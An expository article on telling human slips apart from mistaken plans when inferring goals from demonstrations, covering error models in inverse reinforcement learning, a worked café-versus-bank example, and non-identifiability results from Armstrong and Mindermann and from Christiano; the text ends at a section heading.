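# Separating slips from mistaken plans when inferring goals from human demonstrations

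## Slips, mistakes and inferring goals from behaviour

Inferring a goal from a demonstration means working out what a person wants from a record of what they did. Engineers use it to teach robots and software tasks that are hard to write down as rules, and psychologists use much the same mathematics to describe how people infer one another's goals. People make errors, and a learner that ignores this will infer goals they never had. Most methods therefore allow for error, but most treat all errors the same way. Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips, where a person carries out a sound plan badly, from mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong.

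A person who wants a cup of tea might fail to make it because of a slip, a lapse or a mistake. It is a slip if she presses the switch on the toaster instead of the one on the kettle next to it. It is a lapse if she fills the kettle and puts a teabag in a cup but forgets to switch the kettle on. It is a mistake if she fills the kettle, switches it on and waits, not knowing that the heating element burned out last night.

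She wants tea in every case, and an observer should conclude that she does, but the reasoning differs. Pressing the toaster is weak evidence about her goal and the teabag is strong evidence, so the observer should give the teabag more weight. In the lapse, she leaves out an action rather than taking a wrong one, and the observer might misread the omission as a choice (perhaps she wanted cold water). With the broken kettle, the observer shouldn't discount any of her actions. Filling a kettle and switching it on is excellent evidence that she wants hot water, as long as the observer judges it by what she believed about the kettle. An observer who knows the kettle is broken, and assumes she knows it too, will look for some odd goal that would explain using a broken kettle.

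Neither a slip nor a mistake changes the demonstrator's goal. But the kind of error determines how much the observer should count each action as evidence for that goal, and which beliefs the observer should use to judge that action.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

A person's goal is the outcome she wants, and her plan is the sequence of actions she intends to take to reach it. A slip is an action that departs from the plan she meant to carry out. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) built a theory of slips from roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. On his account, an intention activates a set of smaller stored routines, which he calls schemas, and each routine fires when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. Because the match need not be exact, a routine can fire in the wrong place or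 at the wrong moment, or fail to fire, even though the intention hasn't changed.

In Norman's own example, he is driving to the fish store along a route that nearly coincides with his way home. If the routine for the detour is not active enough when he reaches the turn, the stronger habit takes over and he arrives home without fish. Anyone following the car would have seen only the turns that a driver going home would make. Another incident in the collection is even harder for an observer to interpret. A smoker who wanted cigarettes accidentally put his twenty cents into the coffee machine and, since he could not get the money back, took the coffee. Someone who saw only that minute would conclude that he wanted coffee. An observer who also saw his earlier trips to borrow change and his later trip to the cigarette machine could infer that he wanted cigarettes.

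A mistake is an action carried out as intended under a plan that does not serve the goal, because of a false belief, a wrong rule or not looking far enough ahead. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, classes errors up to and including the formation of an intention as mistakes, and errors in carrying it out as slips. James Reason, who wrote *Human Error* (1990), makes nearly the same distinction. In his wording, as reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, slips and lapses come from a failure in the "execution and/or storage of an action sequence", whether or not the plan was good. One episode can therefore contain both kinds of error. For example, a person can fill a broken kettle, believing it works (a mistake), and then spoon salt into the cup instead of sugar (a slip).

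Reason's definition of a mistake is wider than the one above in that it covers failures in choosing an objective as well as failures in choosing the means. By his definition, someone who sets out to make tea when coffee would have pleased her more has made a mistake, even though her actions do aim at tea. An observer who infers "tea" is right about her goal but has not learned what would have pleased her more. The claim that the goal survives the error therefore holds only for mistakes in the narrower sense, where someone chooses the wrong means to a goal.

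Lapses are failures of memory, such as forgetting a step. Norman classes them as slips (his example is starting a coffee maker without water), while Reason gives them their own name. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), a report on patient safety, distinguishes slips, which an onlooker can see, from lapses, which an onlooker cannot. In both, the person carries out a sound plan badly, so lapses count as slips wherever the difference does not matter.

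The border between slips and mistakes is not always clear, even in Norman's writing. In his 1980 report he classifies misjudging the situation as a mistake, but in his 1981 article he counts some of these misclassifications as slips. He calls them mode errors, and the standard example is a typist who enters text while the editor is waiting for commands. The 1980 classification is more useful for inferring the typist's goal, because the typist meant to press exactly those keys, and the keystrokes make sense once the observer knows which mode the typist thought the editor was in.

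Reason also distinguishes violations from errors. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, as when construction workers in *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* choose to climb without their protective equipment. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster involved both slips and violations. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, recounts from Reason's memoir that a slip left the reactor at too low a power, and the operators then knowingly continued their test against procedure, partly because they did not understand the reactor's physics and partly because they were determined to finish. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, traces many accidents to operators who disable safety defences in pursuit of goals that seem sensible at the time. A learner that discounts violations as it would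 slips therefore loses information about what people want. A worker who leaves his harness on the ground, for example, is showing how he weighs time and comfort against risk.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions in which a person, the demonstrator, performs a task. Examples include the GPS trace of a taxi and the joint angles of a robot arm that someone steers by hand. The record doesn't include the demonstrator's intention, and the psychologists' definitions all depend on it. Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) sorts errors with a short series of questions: did the person intend to act, did the actions go as planned, and did they achieve the desired outcome? Only the demonstrator can answer the first two with any authority. For the same reason, Norman tried to collect a note of what the person had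 been thinking with each slip.

The same action can result from a slip or a mistaken plan. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) lists a text sent to the wrong person among its examples of slips. If the sender wrongly believed that the number was her friend's, she would have made a mistake instead, but the phone's record would look the same. Some demonstrations contain a clue, because people notice many of their slips as they make them and undo them, leaving a visible correction. A person with a mistaken plan sees nothing to correct until the result isn't what they wanted.

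The two broad ways to learn from demonstrations are imitation learning and reward inference. Imitation learning trains a system to act as the demonstrator did. In its simplest form, it fits a direct mapping from situations to actions, without representing a goal. Reward inference looks for the goal behind the actions in the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how much the demonstrator wants it. Its main form is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as recovering the reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour and a model of how actions change the world. The two approaches overlap, since a system can infer a reward function first and then imitate the demonstrator by pursuing it.

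*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes inferring a reward function as often harder, conceptually and computationally, than learning a direct mapping from states to actions, but better at revealing why the demonstrator acted. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward function is the most transferable description of a task, because a system can use it to work out new behaviour when its surroundings change. For example, if the kettle's element burns out, a system that has learned that the goal is tea can boil water in a saucepan instead of continuing to fill the kettle, as a system that had learned only that action would.

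Reward inference needs an error model, an assumption about how often and in what way demonstrators go wrong. If a learner assumed that people never err, a single mistaken press on the toaster by someone who wanted tea would make it rule out the right goal for good. A learner can also rule out too few goals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which everything a person does is equally good. The error model determines how far behaviour may stray from the best course before another goal becomes the better explanation.

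Plain imitation copies errors because it has no explicit error model. A system that reproduces the demonstrator's actions in their observed proportions will also reproduce slips, such as occasionally pressing the toaster. If it instead always takes the most common action in each situation, it will leave out rare, scattered slips but still copy mistakes, because a demonstrator with a false belief acts on it every time, making the wrong action the most common one. In effect, the imitator relies on the assumption that errors are rare and do not repeat, which fits slips far better than mistakes.

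### Error as uniform noise

Reward inference mostly uses two error models, and both attribute every departure from the best action to a single random process. Under the constant-error model, the person acts at random with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise takes the best action. All wrong actions are equally likely, so the tea-maker is as likely to put the kettle in the fridge as to press the switch beside it. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person, so errors become rarer as they lose more value. A single parameter sets how strongly the person favours higher-value actions.

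The Boltzmann model came into this field through a few papers that used it for rather different reasons. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a method that did not require an infallible expert. They made the probability of each action grow exponentially with the long-run reward that the best behaviour could still earn after it, and called the result a "Boltzmann-type distribution" after the formula in physics. They chose it for convenience, not on the basis of a study of human error, explaining that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with".

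They tested the method on two simulated imperfect demonstrators in random artificial worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. One had not finished learning its task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead, which makes its errors mistakes of planning in the sense above. The method recovered rewards substantially better than an earlier algorithm from Ng and Russell for both demonstrators, so a uniform noise model can cope with some mistakes. But the earlier algorithm made no allowance for error, so the comparison supports having an error model over having none and doesn't test whether a model with one source of error is enough.

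Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions. They derived it from the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probability distribution that matches the observed behaviour without further assumptions. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77% for a model with action-by-action noise like Ramachandran and Amir's and 72% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. Before fitting the model, they discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. This may have removed some of the clearest slips, because a driver who misses a turn and circles back produces a cyclic trip.

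Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied the same rule in psychology to explain how people infer one another's goals. They describe the randomness as "noise or variability in how agents can execute their plans", which is close to a definition of slips. Their agents know their surroundings fully, so they cannot act on false beliefs. Ramachandran and Amir, however, take the parameter to measure the expert's ability to choose good actions, which is a matter of planning. Both readings use the same formula, and a learner that fits its one parameter to real people will combine their slips and mistakes into a single number.

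Reason's work casts doubt on whether the blend is harmless. Errors, he writes, "are not random and they take recurrent and predictable forms". In *A Life in Error*, he traces his interest to the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into a teapot. He was about to put in the tea when the cat started howling. Both routines were habitual, and a teapot, like a cat's bowl, is something one can spoon food into. Under the constant-error model, he would have been just as likely to spoon the cat food into the sink.

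Another problem for the Boltzmann model is that a slip need not become less likely as its consequences get worse. In the Institute of Medicine's example, a doctor means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg, a small slip that could kill the patient. Reason warns against assuming a symmetry between the causes of an error and its effects, and the Boltzmann model has something like that symmetry built in. None of this proves that a more detailed error model would infer goals better, since a crude model can do well if its faults seldom change which goal it ranks as most likely.

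### What would count as better

The question is whether reward inference and imitation learning do better when they separate slips from mistakes than when they treat all error as uniform noise. "Better" has at least three meanings in this literature. Ramachandran and Amir measure accuracy about the goal, as the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, and performance, as the reward a system loses when it acts on what it inferred. Ziebart and colleagues cannot measure accuracy about the goal for real taxi drivers, whose true rewards nobody knows, so they score predictions of behaviour.

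A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model may correctly predict that a person will press the toaster one morning in fifty and still be wrong about what she wants for breakfast. A system can perform perfectly with an inaccurate reward function if the same behaviour is best under both the inferred and true rewards. The value of separating the errors depends on the system's task. A machine that makes the tea itself doesn't need to predict when its owner will reach for the wrong switch, whereas one meant to stop her hand in time needs little besides that prediction.

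## How each error model turns actions into evidence

An error model supplies one part of the calculation in goal inference: the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given goal would have acted as the demonstrator did. The learner works out a likelihood for each candidate goal and multiplies it by the prior, the probability of that goal before the demonstration began. In symbols,

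$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \propto P(a_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T}, g)\,P(g)$$

Here $g$ is a goal, $a_{1:T}$ are the actions from step 1 to the last step $T$, and $s_{1:T}$ are the situations in which the person took them. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the products to add up to one.

When the goals start out equally likely, only the ratio of the action's likelihoods under each goal matters. If people who want tea are ten times as likely to reach for a teabag as people who want coffee, reaching for one multiplies the odds of tea by ten. If both groups would do it equally often, the action isn't evidence for either goal, however odd it looks.

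### Models with one source of error

The constant-error model needs only one number, the error rate $\varepsilon$:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } a \text{ is the best action for } g \text{ in } s \\ \varepsilon/(n-1) & \text{for each of the other actions} \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions available. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability $1-\varepsilon$, as in *Agents and Devices* (2018), which uses this likelihood to judge whether a system's behaviour looks goal-directed. *Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead defines $\varepsilon$ as the chance of picking at random from all the actions, including the right one. With two actions, a 10% chance of picking at random then means a 5% chance of being wrong.

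The Boltzmann model replaces "best or not" with a graded value:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward that a person with goal $g$ can still collect if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action $a'$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favors actions with higher $Q_g$. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular random-choice model in reward inference and describes its two extremes. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, her choices approach perfect ones.

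Only differences in value matter, because the ratio of the probabilities of two actions is $\exp(\beta \times \text{difference in value})$. Suppose people choosing between two actions take the worse one 5% of the time when it wastes a minute. That rate determines how often they would take it if it wasted more time: about 0.3% of the time for two minutes and 0.015% for three. Under the constant-error model, all three rates would be 5%. If every wrong action wastes the same amount of time, the two models give identical probabilities.

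The steep fall in the Boltzmann model causes trouble when people make expensive slips, and an early paper on learning from human feedback patched it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. They modelled the answers with a Boltzmann-type rule for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a clip rises exponentially with its total reward. To this they added a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random:

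$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = 0.9 \times \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards of the clips. Their reason was that raters have a constant probability of error, which does not shrink to zero as the gap in reward becomes extreme. If one clip is better by 10 units, the plain rule gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.005%, so a single careless click could force a large change in the inferred reward. With the added term the probability of a wrong answer never falls below 5%.

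The term accounts only for slips. A rater who misunderstands the task will repeatedly give wrong answers, but the formula still treats each one as a separate accident. The term also did not become standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual reward model as Bradley–Terry without it.

Economists have tested similar combinations on people's choices between gambles, where they call the constant error a "tremble". In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, two samples of 46 people each faced 90 pairs of options. The best-fitting model combined a tremble with preferences that shift from choice to choice, and the trembles became rarer with experience. This supports including more than one source of variation, but it does not show that slips and mistaken plans are the right two, because shifting preferences are not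 mistaken plans.

### Why one source cannot produce a run of related errors

To score a whole demonstration, the one-source models multiply the probabilities of the separate steps:

$$P(a_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T}, g) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Multiplying the action probabilities assumes that, once the goal and current situation are known, an error at one step does not change the probability of an error at the next. This holds fairly well for many slips. Someone who accidentally presses the toaster switch is not much more likely to put salt in her tea a minute later. The assumption works poorly for mistakes, because a single false belief can cause several errors. Someone who believes that a broken kettle works will fill it, switch it on and wait for it.

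*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that the version of the Boltzmann model that scores whole paths treats a person's errors as independent of one another, and illustrates this with a commuter. She can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days running. If the learner knows that her goal is the office, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats her four choices of route A as unrelated accidents.

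Laidlaw and Dragan propose that the person randomly chooses one policy, a rule that fixes how she acts in every situation, and then keeps to it. Better policies start out exponentially more probable, but after seeing her take route A for four days, the learner shifts towards policies that include route A. They tested this model on recorded human games of Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchen layouts, while their model did nearly as well as one trained on a separate collection of human games. This is strong evidence that people's departures from the best action are consistent over time, but weaker evidence about goal inference, because they gave every reward-based model the correct reward and left inferring rewards to future work.

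### A likelihood with two levels

A two-level error model inserts the plan between the goal and the actions. The learner cannot see the plan, so it adds up the possibilities:

$$P(a_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T}, g) = \sum_{p} P(p \mid g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, p)$$

A person with goal $g$ adopts plan $p$ with probability $P(p \mid g)$. Sound plans get most of this probability, and mistaken plans share the rest. Slips enter through $P(a_t \mid s_t, p)$, the probability of the action given the state and plan. In the simplest version, the person takes the action the plan prescribes with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and each of the $n-1$ other actions with probability $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. This formula resembles the constant-error model, except that it measures errors against the person's own plan instead of the best action.

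Other choices would fit the same framework. For example, one robot model uses the Boltzmann formula at both levels, with a separate temperature for each.

A slip model multiplies in a small probability for each wrong action, so three slips at a rate of 5% have a joint probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. A mistaken-plan model multiplies in a small probability once, however many wrong actions follow from the plan. If 1% of people form the plan, three wrong steps in a row have a probability of nearly 1%.

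### A worked example

For example, a person starts in the middle of a street with a café (goal A) at one end and a bank (goal B) at the other. They take three steps towards the bank, then turn round and take two steps towards the café. The two goals are equally likely at the outset. At each step the person can move towards A or B, and the slip rate is 5%.

With slips alone, someone who wants the café must have slipped three times and stepped correctly twice, while someone who wants the bank must have slipped twice and stepped correctly three times:

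$$P(\text{steps} \mid A) = 0.05^3 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.000113$$
$$P(\text{steps} \mid B) = 0.95^3 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.002143$$

The second number is 19 times the first, so the café's probability is 1/20, or 5%. The order of the steps makes no difference. If the person had zigzagged, taking the same three steps towards the bank and two towards the café, the answer would still be 5%, even though a zigzag looks like indecision and a single turn looks like someone correcting herself.

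Now add a 1% chance, under either goal, of following a mistaken plan for exactly the run of steps that departs from that goal. For the café, this means a plan that heads for the bank for three steps and then turns round. For the bank, it means a plan that turns towards the café for the last two steps. Either plan prescribes all five observed steps, so each explains them without any slip, with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$. The likelihoods become

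$$P(\text{steps} \mid A) = 0.99 \times 0.000113 + 0.01 \times 0.774 \approx 0.00785$$
$$P(\text{steps} \mid B) = 0.99 \times 0.002143 + 0.01 \times 0.774 \approx 0.00986$$

and the café rises to about 44%. This is a large change, but what the learner has gained is mostly doubt. The mistake term adds the same amount to both likelihoods, so it can pull the answer towards even odds and never past them.

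To get past even odds, the learner needs information about how likely the mistake is under each goal. Suppose the café moved last month from the bank's end of the street to the other. Someone who wants coffee and remembers the old address would walk towards the bank, notice the mistake and turn back. The bank hasn't moved, so someone who wants to go there has no comparable reason to turn back. If the probability of the mistaken plan is 1% when the goal is the café and 0.01% when it is the bank, the likelihood for the bank falls to about 0.00222 and the probability that the goal is the café rises to about 78%.

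| Assumed mistakes | Likelihood under A (café) | Likelihood under B (bank) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, slips only | 0.00011 | 0.00214 | 5% |
| 1% under both goals | 0.00785 | 0.00986 | 44% |
| 1% under A, 0.01% under B | 0.00785 | 0.00222 | 78% |
| 1% under both, spread over all detours | 0.00072 | 0.00272 | 21% |

In the last row, the learner knows that people make detours but not which ones. There are fifteen ways to place one unbroken detour within five steps, from a single wrong step to all five. If the 1% is shared equally among them, only a fifteenth of it goes to the detour that fits the steps perfectly, and the café gets about 21%. A mistake model therefore helps much more when it specifies which mistakes are plausible for which goal than when it only allows for some unspecified mistake.

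The same sensitivity means that a wrong mistake model can lead the learner to favour the wrong goal. Suppose the person wanted the bank and turned round because of two slips. The slip-only learner assigns the bank a probability of 95%, while a learner that wrongly assumes the café's special mistake assigns it 22%.

### Run length as a cue

A two-level model also lets the learner ask, for a given goal, whether the person slipped or had the wrong plan. Keep the 5% slip rate and the 1% chance of a mistaken plan, and consider $k$ wrong steps in a row. The odds of a mistake against $k$ separate slips are

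$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95^k}{0.99 \times 0.05^k} = \frac{19^k}{99}$$

One wrong step favours a slip over a mistaken plan by about 5 to 1. Two wrong steps favour a mistaken plan by about 3.6 to 1, and three by about 69 to 1. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an everyday example. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys, an observer might see a mistaken action, but if she walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back, a mistaken plan is more likely.

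The number of wrong steps in a row needed before a mistaken plan becomes a better explanation than slips depends on how careful the person is. For someone who slips 20% of the time, each further wrong step multiplies the odds of a mistaken plan by 4 instead of 19, and it takes four such steps. Some mistaken plans involve only one wrong action. A doctor who wrongly believes that 10 mg is the right dose writes it once, and the prescription looks exactly like a slip of the pen.

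Runs of wrong actions can also have causes other than a mistaken plan, such as a single slip. Norman's driver missed the turn for the fish store and then made a series of turns towards home. A learner using the odds above would wrongly call this slip a mistake. The label hardly matters for inferring the goal, because the learner would still count the drive home as one error instead of many, and the fish store would remain a plausible goal.

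Li and colleagues model inattention as switching between an engaged state, in which a person follows her usual way of choosing, and a random state, in which she picks any option. Because each state tends to last, errors come in clusters. In their simulations, a model with a constant error rate raised its noise estimate to account for the inattentive periods, so it underestimated how well the person chose when she was paying attention. Letting the noise vary improved the fit significantly on two of four published datasets of human and animal choices. Median gains were small, between 0.16% and 1.21%, but gains were large for a few individuals.

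The direction of the errors helps to separate inattention from a mistaken plan. An inattentive person choosing at random among four actions takes three particular wrong steps in a row with probability 1/64, whereas someone whose plan includes those steps takes them with probability 0.857 at a 5% slip rate. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, the odds after seeing the run are about 55 to 1 in favour of the mistaken plan. With only two actions, they are about 7 to 1. So a long run of wrong steps is good evidence of a mistaken plan mainly when the steps lead somewhere in particular.

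A person may also have changed her mind. In one of Baker and colleagues' models, the goal has a small chance of switching after each action. Under that model, the walker on the street first wanted to reach the bank and then the café. This explanation predicts the same five steps as a mistaken plan to reach the café, so run length cannot distinguish between them.

### Computing the sum over plans

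The café example has only 32 possible sequences of steps, so a learner could check every one. With two actions and twenty steps there are over a million, and real tasks have more actions and more steps. The learner also needs $P(p \mid g)$, the probability that a person with goal $g$ forms plan $p$, and nobody can write out these probabilities by hand for a sizable task.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It models the person with a program that plans as someone with limited patience might, rather than with a table of mistakes. The program searches forward from the current situation, favoring situations that look close to the goal, and stops when it reaches a limit on how many it can explore. This limit is drawn at random for each search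 and averages 38 situations. The search produces a partial plan that leads to some promising point along the way. The simulated person follows this plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then plans again.

This process produces mistakes without anyone having to list them. One test task is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. A planner that judges progress by distance and ignores doors will sometimes use its only key on the nearest door, although it needs two keys to reach the gem. Someone who wants that gem would make this mistake, but someone who wants a gem elsewhere in the maze would not. The mistake is therefore more probable under one goal than another, which is the kind of difference that raised the café's probability from 44% to 78%.

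The observer then runs the planner in reverse, by trial and selection:

1. It starts with a set of guesses, called particles. Each particle pairs a goal with a plan, which is empty at first. The main tests used 10 particles per goal.
2. At each new step, it checks whether each particle's plan reaches that far. If not, it runs the planner to extend the plan, with a fresh random budget.
3. It moves each particle forward as its plan prescribes and compares the predicted situation with the observed one. Particles that predicted well gain weight relative to the rest.
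4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. It can also revise particles, either by trying a goal close to where the person now stands or by replanning from about the point where prediction and observation parted.
5. To find the probability of a goal, it adds up the weights of the particles that carry it.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search reduces computation by replanning as the person acts, so it only has to plan slightly further than the person has gone. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, has to compute the value of the available actions under every candidate goal before it can score a single step.

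In this first version, all errors occur in planning. The simulated person carries out her plan perfectly, so the observer can explain a stray step only by inferring a different plan or by assuming that its own observation of the scene was wrong. Later work introduced the full two-level form. Alanqary and colleagues added a fixed chance of an unplanned action, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models a person who keeps updating her plan and adds Boltzmann noise to her actions.

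### Accuracy and cost

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that both use Boltzmann noise on the actions. The ordinary version estimated values by sampling situations at random. The "oracle" version sampled from the situations that occur in the test demonstrations, which no real observer could know in advance. The tasks were a taxi picking up a passenger, the maze with gems, spelling words with lettered blocks, and a simulated attack on computer servers. The table gives the share of demonstrations in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the steps, and the average computing time per step.

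| Task | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attack (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The new algorithm was far more accurate than the ordinary version, the baseline, on three tasks and needed far less computation. In the gem maze it explored about 2,100 situations, while the baseline sampled 250,000. But the baseline did no better than guessing on those tasks, scoring 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty. It failed because its value estimates had not converged, so these results are weak evidence about whether its error model was wrong. Its estimates did converge in the taxi task, which has only 125 situations,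 and there it was more accurate than the new algorithm by the three-quarter mark.

The oracle version is a better comparison of error models because its values were usable on every task. It was ahead after three-quarters of the way in all four tasks. Sequential Inverse Plan Search was ahead after one quarter and after one half in three of them, including 74% against 44% in the gem maze after one quarter. Modelling the plan seems to have let the observer reach the right answer sooner, but not more often in the end. Reaching it sooner is useful for a machine meant to help before the person has finished.

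Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a baseline adapted from plan recognition, which scores a goal by how many extra actions the observed detour adds to the shortest plan. It has a single noise parameter, so it is a uniform noise model applied to whole plans. Three-quarters of the way through the imperfect demonstrations, it ranked the true goal first in 100% of cases on three tasks and 83% in the gem maze, compared with between 67% and 97% for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The baseline needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. Sequential Inverse Plan Search should have had an advantage, because it uses the same planning program, with the same settings, that produced the imperfect demonstrations.

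Sequential Inverse Plan Search has its clearest advantage when a mistake cannot be undone. In one demonstration, the simulated person wants the blue gem, but she ignores two keys she needs and uses her only key on the first door in the way. Sequential Inverse Plan Search identified blue as the likely goal when she turned towards the door, and its estimate stayed on blue. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had favoured the red gem, and its estimate stopped changing once the key was gone. She could no longer reach any gem, so no action was better than another under any goal, and her actions gave no further evidence. The plan-recognition method, which assumes that every goal remains reachable, went back to treating the three gems as equally likely.

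The accuracy figures include few such cases because most tasks do not allow irreversible failure. The speeds also come from a version of the algorithm that omits particle revision (step 4). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that badly failed plans require this revision, but that it is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm down.

On plans made by five people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks. On simulated demonstrators who planned exactly as the algorithm assumed, the figures were 73% in the maze and 87% with the blocks. The planning program therefore seems to approximate human planning fairly well in the maze and less well with the blocks, though five people are too few to be sure. The paper does not report how the baselines did on the same human plans.

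## When errors and goals cannot be told apart

The algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identifies a wasted key as a mistake only because it assumes that people plan by searching a limited distance ahead, acting, and searching again. Without that assumption, the wasted key could have other explanations, such as that the person wanted to open that door. Behaviour alone cannot rule this out, however much of it the learner observes, and this limits what any error model can achieve.

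### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the flaws in the person's reasoning, such as false beliefs and short-sightedness. A learner that watches the person for long enough can learn their policy, $\pi$, but to learn what they want, it has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

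Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. They then pick out three pairs that fit perfectly and are plainly wrong. Applied to the woman who fills a broken kettle every morning and waits for it to boil, the pairs are:

- **No wants at all.** Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her usual behaviour whatever she wants.
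- **A perfect planner with odd wants.** She gets a reward of 1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other, and she always picks the most rewarding action. She fills broken kettles because she likes doing so.
- **A perfectly perverse planner with reversed wants.** She gets −1 for each action she in fact takes, and she always picks the least rewarding action. She hates filling broken kettles and does it for that reason.

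Each pair predicts her behaviour exactly as well as the intended explanation, that she wants tea and wrongly believes the kettle works. A machine that acts on the wrong pair can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not rescue the intended pair

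Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program that produces the simplest fitting pair needs one short extra instruction to get the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and another to turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. The programs for those three pairs are therefore never much longer than the program for the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so "wants tea" and "wants to avoid tea" come out about equally simple.

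The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was intended.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to record the size of every human bias, including the fact that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, preferring simpler pairs still only produces a tie. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't break the tie. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't break it either, because a new degenerate pair can use one of the old ones in half of all situations and another in the rest.

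Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't separate errors from goals either, as Paul Christiano argues in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants, a problem Christiano considers wide open. Because the table already predicts her behaviour perfectly, better prediction cannot favour one account of her goals over another. A perfectly accurate model of her leads to a perfect imitation of her, errors included. To do better than she does, a machine must discard her errors, and only the error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", can identify them.

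Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow domains, where people act nearly rationally. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one point to another but probably not for designing a city. The kettle example is also a narrow domain, and hardly anyone would misread the goal there, but that is because people already know that others want hot drinks and seldom collect broken appliances.

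### Repetition removes slips and confirms mistakes

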